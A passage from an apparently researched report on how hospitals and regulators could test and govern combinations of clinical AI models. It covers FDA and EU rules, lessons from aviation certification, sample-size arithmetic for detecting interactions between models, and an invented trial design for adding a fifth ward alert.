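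*Accuracy Is Not Risk*, the paper with the breast-imaging example, shows how much can go wrong at such a link. Humpherys and Jones imagine a model that gives a patient with chest discomfort a 52% chance of acid reflux and a 30% chance of one of three dangerous conditions. If the model passes on only the word "reflux", the next program looks up the risk for reflux patients and reports a 0.1% chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. If the model passes on all its probabilities, the program reports 5.6%, even though the model's top diagnosis is the same.

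To qualify as a non-device, the second program should identify its inputs and warn about missing or corrupted ones. This helps a clinician notice an unreliable input, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for testing it. Humpherys and Jones propose that developers validate the final risk as well as the label, and repeat the validation whenever the model, the screen its users see or the patient population changes. They present this as their own proposal, not an FDA requirement. They also list the agency's general guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, as still a draft in September 2026.

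The FDA lists software that warns of drug interactions as an example of a non-device. The agency therefore does not review this tool for checking combinations as a device, provided it meets all four conditions.

### Testing a device with its users

Human factors engineering studies how people use a device and where they make mistakes. On May 29, 2026, the FDA issued final guidance on how much of this work a maker should include in an application, and it began applying the guidance on August 1. FDA staff explained the guidance at a July event, recorded as *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

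The amount of evidence the FDA asks for depends on what is new. A maker that changes only its algorithm, with no change to the screen, users, uses, setting, training or labelling, can submit a conclusion and a short summary. The FDA's example is a program that gets better at detecting lesions in the gut. By contrast, new touchscreen controls for an implanted drug pump call for a full report and tests with users.

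Updating an algorithm can change how people respond to it even if the screen stays the same. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) discusses a monitoring program that the FDA had used as an example. A new version has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as the old one but warns staff 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable. If nothing seems wrong with the patient when the alert appears, staff may doubt the alerts and dismiss more of them. Under the 2026 guidance, a summary could be enough for this update unless the maker changed the label to mention the earlier warning, in which case it might have to submit more.

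A maker could also study how staff respond when other alerts are present. The FDA's companion guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), updated in August, is meant to make devices safe for their intended users, uses and "use environments". A ward's other alerts are arguably part of that environment. But a maker selling to hundreds of hospitals can test in only a few typical wards, which may all differ from the ward where a hospital later installs its fourth alert.

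### What European law adds

Article 22 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation applies to anyone who combines devices that carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and places them on the market as a system or procedure pack. That person must declare that they have verified, following the manufacturers' instructions, that the devices are compatible with each other, and that they used suitable methods to check and validate the work of combining them.

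If the combination includes a device without a CE mark, or if the devices are not compatible given their original purposes, the law treats the whole system as a device in its own right. Whoever combined the parts takes on a manufacturer's obligations, and the system must go through the conformity assessment for its level of risk.

A hospital's own combination of products may fall outside Article 22 for two reasons. First, placing something on the market means supplying it to others commercially, and a hospital that buys three products and runs them on its own wards isn't normally selling them as a system. Second, the Regulation defines a system as products meant to work together for a specific medical purpose. A fall alert and a sepsis alert have no common purpose, even if the same nurse receives both.

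Other parts of the Regulation may still apply. If a device is intended for use with other equipment, its maker must ensure that the whole combination is safe. A hospital that writes software to join two models into a diagnostic tool may be making a new device. Under certain conditions, devices that a health institution makes and uses in-house are exempt from many of the Regulation's requirements, but they must still meet the general standards of safety and performance.

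The EU's AI Act comes closest of these rules to describing the problem. Article 72 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to monitor it after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The maker's technical documentation must also describe how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems. But the maker can't analyse these interactions unless hospitals tell it what else they are running.

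Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems. A hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, inform the maker and stop using it. These duties apply to each system separately. A hospital that noticed harm from a combination would probably have to report it, but Article 26 doesn't require it to look for combinations.

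Hospitals do not yet have to meet these duties for medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028, at the latest.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) note in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that the Act expects audits but gives little guidance on which part of a system to audit, who should do it and what to measure. They add that it is unclear when an organization that builds a general-purpose model into its own system has modified that model enough to take on further legal obligations.

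### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance is voluntary and has seven elements:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
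- training

None of the seven elements covers interactions between tools, though several could be applied to them. For example, a safety event report could list every model that had assessed the patient, and a governance committee could check each new tool against those already running. But a hospital could also follow all seven elements one tool at a time.

Academic proposals have much the same emphasis. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched 10,175 records and found 19 governance frameworks, 8 of them written for individual organizations. They counted how many covered each of six main processes:

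| Process | Frameworks that cover it, of 19 |
|---|---|
| Validation or evaluation | 18 |
| Data governance | 17 |
| Risk assessment and management | 17 |
| Maintenance and monitoring | 16 |
| Identifying the need or problem | 14 |
| Integration | 9 |

Interaction between tools is not one of the six processes, although a framework could include it under risk assessment. Integration, which has the most similar name, is the process that the fewest frameworks cover. Many frameworks would also be hard to apply. Alami and colleagues scored them from 1 to 7 on implementability, which includes feasibility and the resources needed, and 17 of the 19 got 3 or less.

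Research on auditing AI has begun to consider combinations. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that focus on the integration of systems. About a third concerned health care, more than any other field, and nearly two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one. Audits of several AI systems usually dealt with a general-purpose model built into a more specialized product, and often assessed the two separately instead of testing how they interact. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, so later work is not included.

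### Whether regulators should approve the whole system

Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should judge the whole system in which a medical AI product works, including its users. They cite software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In the early 2000s, the US government's health insurance programs encouraged its use with payments, but a later study found that physicians performed no better with it and in some ways worse. The researchers think this happened because the result depends on both the product and how people work with it.

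The system also extends beyond the ward. A regulator might clear a product on the understanding that doctors can overrule it, but doctors may rarely do so if an insurer pays only for treatments the software recommends. A review of the product alone would not reveal this.

The fullest version of the proposal would have a regulator approve a product for one hospital and perhaps for named, trained users. The regulator would consider staffing, workflow, doctors' training, insurers' rules and liability law. Approval would be provisional, because the hospital can change even if the software doesn't. Gerke and colleagues offer a loose precedent from the United Kingdom. A fertility clinic there needs a license to use mitochondrial replacement, which prevents a mother from passing on certain diseases, and a further approval for each patient.

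The examples mostly concern one AI product and the people around it, but the argument extends easily to other models. If the system includes staffing and insurance rules, it also includes an alert from another model that reached the same nurse a minute earlier.

The main difficulty is scale. Approving each reported use at each hospital in the 2025 survey described earlier would take roughly 17,000 decisions, about 50 times the number of AI devices the FDA authorized that year, not counting reviews of later changes. Gerke and colleagues concede that full system approval is out of reach for today's regulators, who lack the expertise and resources, would face political obstacles and cannot control how people behave. They also accept that it might be undesirable because it could limit innovation. It would also conflict with the long-standing principle that the FDA does not regulate the practice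 of medicine.

They therefore suggest smaller steps, such as fuller studies of how doctors and nurses react to a product, required training, continued monitoring, and clinical trials in the settings where hospitals plan to use the product. Such trials could detect some interactions, but only with the models running at the trial sites.

### Hospitals, platform vendors and the cost of delay

The case for making hospitals responsible rests on what they know and control. A hospital can find out which models it runs, what thresholds it has set and how many nurses are on duty at 2 a.m. No maker or regulator has all of that information. The hospital can also switch a model off the same day.

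Many hospitals lack the means to use it. Robert Califf, the former FDA commissioner, doubted that any US health system could validate even one algorithm in clinical use, and testing several together is harder. Hospitals may also lack access to the software. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca in which outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. A hospital that buys most of its models would have the same problem. If the law made it responsible anyway, it could be liable for failures it could not investigate.

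Another possibility is the platform vendor, usually the company that supplies the electronic record system. Many alerts appear on its screens, and it can log who saw them and how those people responded. It also has many customers, so it could test a common combination once instead of hundreds of hospitals each testing it. The FDA's interoperability guidance partly supports this, since it holds integrators responsible for the systems they build.

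But record vendors also sell models. A vendor that judged combinations would sometimes be judging a competitor's product against its own, so outsiders would need to see its methods. It may also have no data on software that runs elsewhere, such as a scheduling program or a bedside sensor. And it can't tell from its logs alone whether a ward has enough staff to answer the alerts.

Another objection is that more review would keep useful tools from patients, as critics argued about the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), these critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the agency had inhibited new products by adding conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The FDA has since moved closer to their position. Gonzalez and Newberger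 (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that Commissioner Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the agency made such changes without first asking for public comment.

If an alert prevents deaths, patients may die while a regulator studies how it works with other software. This is a strong argument against requiring a national regulator to approve every combination before use. It is a weaker argument against a hospital's own check, which could happen while staff set up the new model and cover only the pairs of models that share patients, staff or data. Faster entry to the market also leaves hospitals with more products to combine, fewer of which will have had a federal review.

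### How aviation approves an installation

Aviation regulators approve a part and its installation separately. In the United States, a company can get a technical standard order authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for equipment such as a radio. This confirms that the design meets a minimum standard and allows the company to manufacture it. Installing the radio in an aircraft requires a separate approval, often through a supplemental type certificate, which covers a particular modification to a particular model of aircraft.

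The safety analysis for a large passenger aircraft has to consider each system both separately and in relation to other systems. An aircraft may have earlier modifications that the holder of a certificate for a new modification doesn't know about. These certificates therefore usually state that the installer must determine whether the new modification is compatible with those already approved. The rules for hospital software don't assign this task to anyone.

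Davis and colleagues identify three features of integration audits in aerospace. Independent outsiders conduct them, they follow a traceable procedure based on a standard, and they test for a fault at the level where it occurs, so finding a system-level fault requires a system-level test. Clearance of a hospital model can have the first two features but not the third, because the maker submits only the model.

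The comparison with aircraft has limits. One approval can cover hundreds of aircraft of the same type because they are nearly alike, but two hospitals seldom run the same models with the same thresholds and staffing.

The rules also do not guarantee safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration. Boeing had updated and deployed the aircraft's control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the whole system, and pilots had no training in countering the resulting errors. An installation rule protects people only if someone competent does the review and the people who operate the system hear about the change.

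Aviation's record-keeping would be easier to copy. An aircraft's owner must keep records of its major alterations, so an installer can see what earlier work a new part might affect. A hospital could keep a similar record for each ward, listing every model in use with its version, threshold, inputs and the staff who receive its output. The hospital could start one without a new law or a regulator's permission.

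## Ways to test the models together

A hospital with 20 models could not test every combination of them, because each model can be on or off, which gives 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible subsets. Testing only the 190 pairs would miss problems that appear when three or more models run together. Suppose a nurse can answer 10 alerts a shift and three models each send 4. Any two of them send 8, which the nurse can manage, but all three send 12. Twenty models form 1,140 groups of three.

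In practice, a hospital runs one set of models at a time. When it considers a new model, it only needs to compare the current set with and without that model, which takes no more patients than an ordinary trial. Finding out how two particular models affect each other takes far more patients.

### Sample sizes for an interaction

Suppose a trial has *N* patients, and the outcome varies between patients with a standard deviation of *σ*. A trial of model A alone compares two groups of *N*/2. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance error, is

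√(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*.

A two-by-two trial has four groups of *N*/4, which get neither model, only A, only B, or both. The interaction adds and subtracts all four averages, and each brings its own error:

√(4 × *σ*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of one model's effect. Halving it takes four times as many patients, so detecting an interaction as large as one model's effect takes four times the sample. Detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times the sample, because the standard error has to be a quarter as large.

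If each model alone lowers the share of patients who deteriorate from 10% to 8%, a trial of one model needs about 6,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

| Interaction | What it means | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | The second model does half the good it does alone | about 100,000 |
| 2 points | The second model adds nothing | about 25,000 |
| 4 points | The pair is no better than no model | about 6,400 |

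The most harmful interactions are therefore the easiest to detect. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Brookes and colleagues that fits the last row. They found that a trial sized for one treatment's effect has little chance of detecting an interaction unless the interaction is nearly twice as large as that effect.

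*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) points out that the factor depends on the comparison. The factors of 4 and 16 apply when the main effect is an average over all the patients in the trial. If the main effect is instead the effect of A when B is off, estimated within the same two-by-two trial, only half the patients contribute to it, and the factors are 2 and 8.

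The same article warns about searching for interactions in a trial that is too small. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a trial finds a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too big. Checking all 190 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce nine or ten false findings even if no pair interacted.

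Uneven groups further increase the number of patients a trial needs. If only 10% of patients are on wards with model B, the trial needs 2.8 times as many patients as it would with an even split, according to the formula Reichmann and colleagues give.

### What a hospital can learn without an experiment

The easiest step is to make an inventory of which models share patients, staff, a queue, data or treatments. Suppose 6 of the 20 models send alerts to the same ward nurses, 4 reorder one reading list, 2 form a pipeline and the other 8 share nothing important. The inventory then reduces the pairs of models to test from 190 to 22. Compiling it still takes work, because hospital executives struggle to get a single view of which AI systems they have and where, according to *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026). An inventory can identify possible interactions but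 can't measure their size, and it misses links that nobody has recorded.

Incident reports also cost little. The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) has run a national network for reporting device problems since 1972, and on August 25, 2026, it extended the network to errors and near misses involving AI. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. By November the network had begun receiving reports about AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

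Reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they are much less likely to reveal an interaction between models, because someone has to notice that something went wrong and connect it to software. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. If a third of these respondents can't say whether they have seen one wrong output, few will recognize a case in which two correct alerts competed for the same nurse's time. Reports also can't show how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

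Simulation comes next in cost. Programs such as multi-QuCAD can estimate delays in a shared queue, and simulations like the one by Vaid and colleagues can explore what retraining might do. A hospital can also replay last year's records through all its models and count the alerts each nurse would have received. Average counts miss much of the strain on nurses. If a nurse gets one alert an hour on average and alerts arrive at random, about 8% of hours bring three or more. Raising the average by a quarter raises that share to 13%. This calculation ignores the tendency of real alerts to cluster around the sickest patients, which a replay would show. But a simulation includes only the reactions its designers put into it, so it can't show how nurses would actually respond to the extra alerts.

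The next step is to run the models silently on live data. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models for patients who have had abdominal surgery, says this can test whether data arrive in time, technical reliability, fit with the workflow, the number of alerts and accuracy on current patients. With several models running, the hospital can also count the patients they all miss, the false alarms they raise for the same patients and how often two models give contradictory advice. It can run the entire set silently only before any of the models go live. Later, it can hide a new model's output while recording the output of the models already in use. Neither arrangement shows how staff would react.

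Once the models are live, the hospital can monitor them together using a log of predictions and responses. It could compare how often nurses answer a sepsis alert after a quiet hour and after an hour with three other alerts. A lower response rate after the busy hour would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the alerts were responsible, because hours with many alerts also have many sick patients.

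Monitoring has to continue because the behavior of a set of models can change without an update. *Validation is not enough* followed four live systems for 18 to 24 months, and their behavior shifted even though their design, thresholds and intended use stayed the same. Outcomes were available within hours or days in acute care, but diagnostic and imaging results took weeks to confirm. Many hospitals don't monitor at all. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024.

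### Switching models on and off

A hospital can test whether one model changes how staff respond to the others by switching it off for a while. If nurses then answer more of the remaining alerts, the model was probably taking some of their attention. A single off period is weak evidence because, as Amusa and colleagues note, before-and-after comparisons can't separate a model's effect from changes that were already under way. One hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, according to ACP Internist, but that pause would reveal little about alert fatigue because the mix of patients was changing at the same time.

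Several on and off periods in random order work better. Each period must be long enough for old habits to fade, since a nurse who has learned to dismiss pop-ups may go on doing so for weeks. This method can't undo changes that a model has already made to the training records of other models. Switching off an alert that probably saves lives is also hard to justify.

A staged rollout introduces the model to wards one group at a time, in random order. On any date some wards have it and others don't, so a general improvement in care affects both. The comparison ends when the last ward gets the model, which makes slow effects hard to see.

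A factorial rollout randomizes two or more models separately, so that some wards have both, some have one and some have neither. It is the only method here that measures *I*(A,B) directly without assuming that the groups are otherwise alike. Factorial drug trials are usually designed to evaluate two treatments in one trial, not to measure their interaction. According to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, researchers with this aim typically calculate the sample size as they would for an ordinary two-group trial. The trial is then too small to detect most interactions. Under the guidance, researchers should state what they assumed about interactions. A hospital reading a factorial trial of two models should check those assumptions before concluding that the models work well together.

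Trials that test for interactions quickly become large. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* simulated factorial drug trials with 3,000 to 12,000 patients, 4 to 16 times as many as in its two-group comparison trial. A full factorial design with five models has 32 combinations, which is more than the number of wards in most hospitals.

### A trial of a fifth alert

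Suppose a hospital has 24 general wards, where nurses receive alerts for sepsis, deterioration, falls and kidney injury. It is considering a fifth model, which warns of delirium, a sudden state of confusion. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.) It could proceed as follows:

1. For two months, the delirium model runs silently on every ward, while researchers measure how nurses respond to the four existing alerts.
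2. The researchers match wards that had similar patients and response rates, then randomly choose one from each pair. Nurses on those 12 wards see the delirium alerts. On the other 12, the model keeps running with its output hidden.
3. The trial lasts six months. The hospital doesn't change any model's version or threshold during that time, except to fix a safety problem.
4. Reviewers who don't know which wards had the new alert examine a sample of charts and decide which alerts were correct.

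The researchers randomize wards instead of patients to avoid the limitation of the Yale kidney-injury trial, in which the same clinicians could treat patients in both groups. For the same reason, nurses who move between wards should stay within one group where possible.

The hospital measures a response and a patient outcome for all five models:

| Model | Response to a correct alert | Patient outcome |
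|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Assessment within an hour | Deaths among patients with sepsis |
| Deterioration | Bedside visit within 15 minutes | Cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to intensive care |
| Falls | Nurse at the bedside within 5 minutes | Falls that cause injury |
| Kidney injury | Review of harmful drugs within a day | Dialysis or worsening kidney function |
| Delirium | Test for confusion during the shift | Days with delirium |

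The main safety measure is the response to correct alerts from the four older models, not the override rate. Suppose nurses now answer 60% of correct sepsis alerts in time, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50%. If nurses' responses were independent, the hospital would need 384 correct alerts in each group. It needs more because nurses on the same ward tend to behave alike. With a modest correlation of 0.02 between responses on the same ward, each ward would need about 87 correct sepsis alerts, or between three and four a week. For rarer alerts, the trial would have to last longer or include more wards.

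Before introducing the new alert, the hospital also has to decide who can stop it. In the Health Data Management report, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urges health systems to settle this in advance. The article separates the decisions to override a tool immediately, suspend it across a unit, and return it to use. In this hospital, the nurse in charge of a shift could hide the delirium alert on one ward at once, a named doctor could suspend it everywhere, and a safety committee would decide whether to restore it.

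At the end of the trial, the hospital withdraws the delirium alert if either of these is true:

- Nurses on the five-alert wards answer fewer correct alerts from any of the older models, by more than chance would explain. For sepsis, that is a gap of about 7 percentage points.
- Patients on those wards don't have fewer days with delirium.

The first condition applies to four models, so a harmless alert would fail it by chance about 10% of the time. The condition could also lead a hospital to remove an alert that does more good than harm, since preventing many cases of delirium might be worth a few late sepsis assessments. A hospital that wants to allow for this should agree on how many late assessments it would accept per case of delirium prevented before it sees the results.

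This design tests whether the fifth alert belongs in the set, but not whether the first four already interfere with each other. Six months may also be too short to show how the delirium alert affects models that the hospital later retrains. If responses fall, the researchers would then need to test whether sending fewer delirium alerts, or sending them to someone else, would solve the problem.

### A limit on total alerts

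A hospital could instead limit the number of alerts a ward receives, so that a new model's alerts would have to replace existing ones. Suppose the limit is 40 a day, the four existing models already send 40, and the delirium model would send 8. Staff could make room by raising the fall model's threshold until it sends 8 fewer, which would remove its lowest-scoring alerts, the ones least likely to be right. If those 8 fall alerts a day find one real danger a week and the 8 delirium alerts find one case a day, the exchange is probably worthwhile, though staff still have to weigh a fall against a case of delirium.

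A single limit covers every combination of models that share the nurses' attention, including the groups of three that tests of pairs would miss. It also gives each department that wants a new alert a reason to ask which old ones could be removed. A similar limit could apply to triage devices. In the simple queue with one radiologist, limiting flags to 15% of the reading list keeps the extra wait for other patients to about 5.5 minutes, however many devices produce the flags.

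However, nobody knows the right number. Even the shape of the curve was uncertain in the primary care study, and hospital nurses may be different. Alerts also vary in how much work they create, so 40 requests for a quick look are easier to handle than 40 full assessments. If the software enforced the limit hour by hour, it would silence alerts on the nights when the most patients were in danger. It would be safer for staff to apply the limit to a ward's average load when they set the thresholds.

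A limit on alerts can replace a test of attention, but not the tests for incompatible treatments, retraining or errors that pass down a pipeline, because it does not address those problems. A hospital could use the trial of the delirium alert to set a better limit, since the trial would show how much the response changes with the number of alerts.

### What researchers and hospitals have done so far

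No hospital seems to have published a test of all its deployed models together. The closest example is the Montreal Heart Institute, where three models run passively on every angiogram, an X-ray examination of the heart and its arteries. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes the software that runs them, which keeps a register of model versions and records when clinicians agree with a result or correct it. One model, CathEF, estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The hospital first ran CathEF silently, then showed clinicians its results, and then monitored its use. The hospital could use such a register to study the three models jointly, but the evaluation described in the paper covered only CathEF.

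Other studies have assessed models one by one. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Models Accurately Predict Clinical Risks in Multiple Hospitals Using Live Data* reports that models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury predicted well in live use. That supports each model's accuracy, which is only the starting point for the trial above. Bedi and colleagues did test whole systems when they compared diagnostic teams, but they used stored records and did not involve clinicians.

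Integration audits, which examine how AI systems fit together and into their surroundings, are a second possible source of methods. The August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues groups its 58 documents by the type of connection they examine. Some cover connections between the parts of a single system, such as whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format. Others cover connections between a system and its users, such as how doctors use its advice to decide which patients to see first. The audits of several AI systems concern pipelines, so they offer little help with separate alerts that compete for a nurse's attention.

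The review also shows how seldom audits measure integration itself. Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities that the documents set out to assess. Technical performance was the most common, in 69% of them. The three qualities specific to integration were much rarer:

| Quality | What the auditor checks | Documents, of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Whether connected parts work in step, such as matching software versions | 6 |
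| Completeness | Whether a process has everything it needs | 5 |
| Oversight | Who has authority to decide, and whether they use it | 4 |

Some audits were presented as system assessments but measured only the system's model. Lack of access was a common obstacle, as in the AstraZeneca audit. The auditors of a hiring platform also could examine only one product because they couldn't access the company's other tools.

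Researchers who work on AI agents have gone further in arguing for whole-system tests. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an agent by its trajectory, the full sequence of steps it takes. An agent might plan a task, search a database, use a tool and pass the result to another agent. It may take different steps the next time, so a tester has to define which variations are acceptable instead of expecting one correct output. The paper recommends setting explicit bounds on what an agent may do, deliberately generating difficult cases, monitoring live runs and keeping evidence that an auditor can check.

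Of the 262 papers mapped, 105 were mainly about agents' behavior but only 14 about whether a validation result stays valid over time. One person screened the papers, and the mapping did not assess their quality. The proposal's examples from medicine, industry and transport are invented, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it catches more failures.

The framework for agents in drug trials is more detailed. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, reviewed 113 sources and interviewed 18 experts. A company using the framework works through four layers:

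1. It defines the agent's task, users, limits and risks. The risk depends on how independently the agent acts, whether its actions are reversible, how transparent it is and what it could do to patients.
2. It sets up basic controls, such as limits on which tools the agent can use.
3. It tests the agent's behavior, including planning, searching, tool use, work with other agents and work with people.
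4. It keeps evidence in proportion to the risk, and specifies which changes require a new validation.

In one example from the interviews, a system ranks hospitals for a drug trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past enrollment. If the information passed between them leaves out how many patients each hospital can take now, the final ranking may still be misleading, and testing either component alone would not reveal the problem.

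VITAL also treats human review as a control that needs its own test. A company doesn't lower a task's initial risk rating because a reviewer is present. Hospitals could adopt this rule for alerts, since they often rely on a nurse or doctor to catch a model's errors without measuring how many are caught.

Burugupalli and colleagues applied the framework to four kinds of work in drug development, but they don't yet know whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions. Several of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA, which have a commercial interest in the use of such agents. The framework is better suited to agents that pass work to each other than to risk scores that are connected only because the same nurse uses them.

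Clinical trials may also have to change. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes treating a deployment as one complex system, in which several models may interact and keep learning. A trial would then test the deployed models together, though its designers would have to specify which changes to the system are allowed.

### Cost, small hospitals and results that expire

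Cost is a good reason not to run a trial for every new model, but a weak reason to skip an inventory, a replay of old records or a log, because these mostly use data the hospital already has. The 24-ward trial makes sense for an alert that goes to busy nurses. The inventory is enough for a model in a separate clinic that shares no staff, patients or data with the others.

A hospital with two wards can't run the trial alone, but it could join one with other hospitals that use the same record system. The results would cover a range of staffing levels and thresholds, so they might not match any one hospital closely. Schabacker advises buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those places are comparable. A small hospital should also ask what other models those places run. The FDA has contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and ECRI is looking for hospitals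 to take part. That work could spare small hospitals some of the effort if it records which other models each site runs.

Results can also go out of date quickly. If each of 20 models gets one update a year, the set changes about every two and a half weeks, and a six-month trial would span ten updates. Nercessian and colleagues offer a partial solution for single models, a trial design that reuses earlier trial data. A trial of an updated version mainly recruits new patients whom only that version rates as high-risk. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut enrollment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million.

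The method assumes that clinicians respond to the same prediction in the same way in both trials. A hospital that had added three alerts between the trials could not rely on this assumption. It would first need to use the log to check whether clinicians' responses had changed.

Most updates shouldn't require a new trial. Staff can run the new version silently beside the old one and compare the number of alerts, the patients flagged and the inputs used. If these barely change, the earlier trial's result probably still holds. But if the new version sends twice as many alerts, nurses will have a heavier load than the one tested in the trial.

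### Whether watching patient outcomes is enough

Some hospitals might prefer to skip these tests and monitor deaths, falls and other patient outcomes instead. If patients are doing well, the models' effects on each other may not seem to matter. Outcomes matter most, and a drop in alert responses that harmed nobody would be a poor reason to withdraw a useful model.

But outcomes can improve while a harmful interaction goes unnoticed. The ward in the earlier example had 100 injuries a year with no models, 90 with either model alone and 95 with both. A hospital that introduced both together would see injuries fall by 5 and might consider the project a success, although either model alone would have prevented 10. The fall would also be hard to distinguish from luck, since a ward that averages 100 injuries a year can easily have 85 or 115.

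Trials also need very large numbers of patients to detect changes in rare outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hospital deaths from 3% to 3.3%, a trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. The delirium trial could detect a 10-point drop in the response to sepsis alerts with about 1,000 correct alerts in each group. The hospital could then act on the weaker response before it had enough data to detect a rise in deaths.
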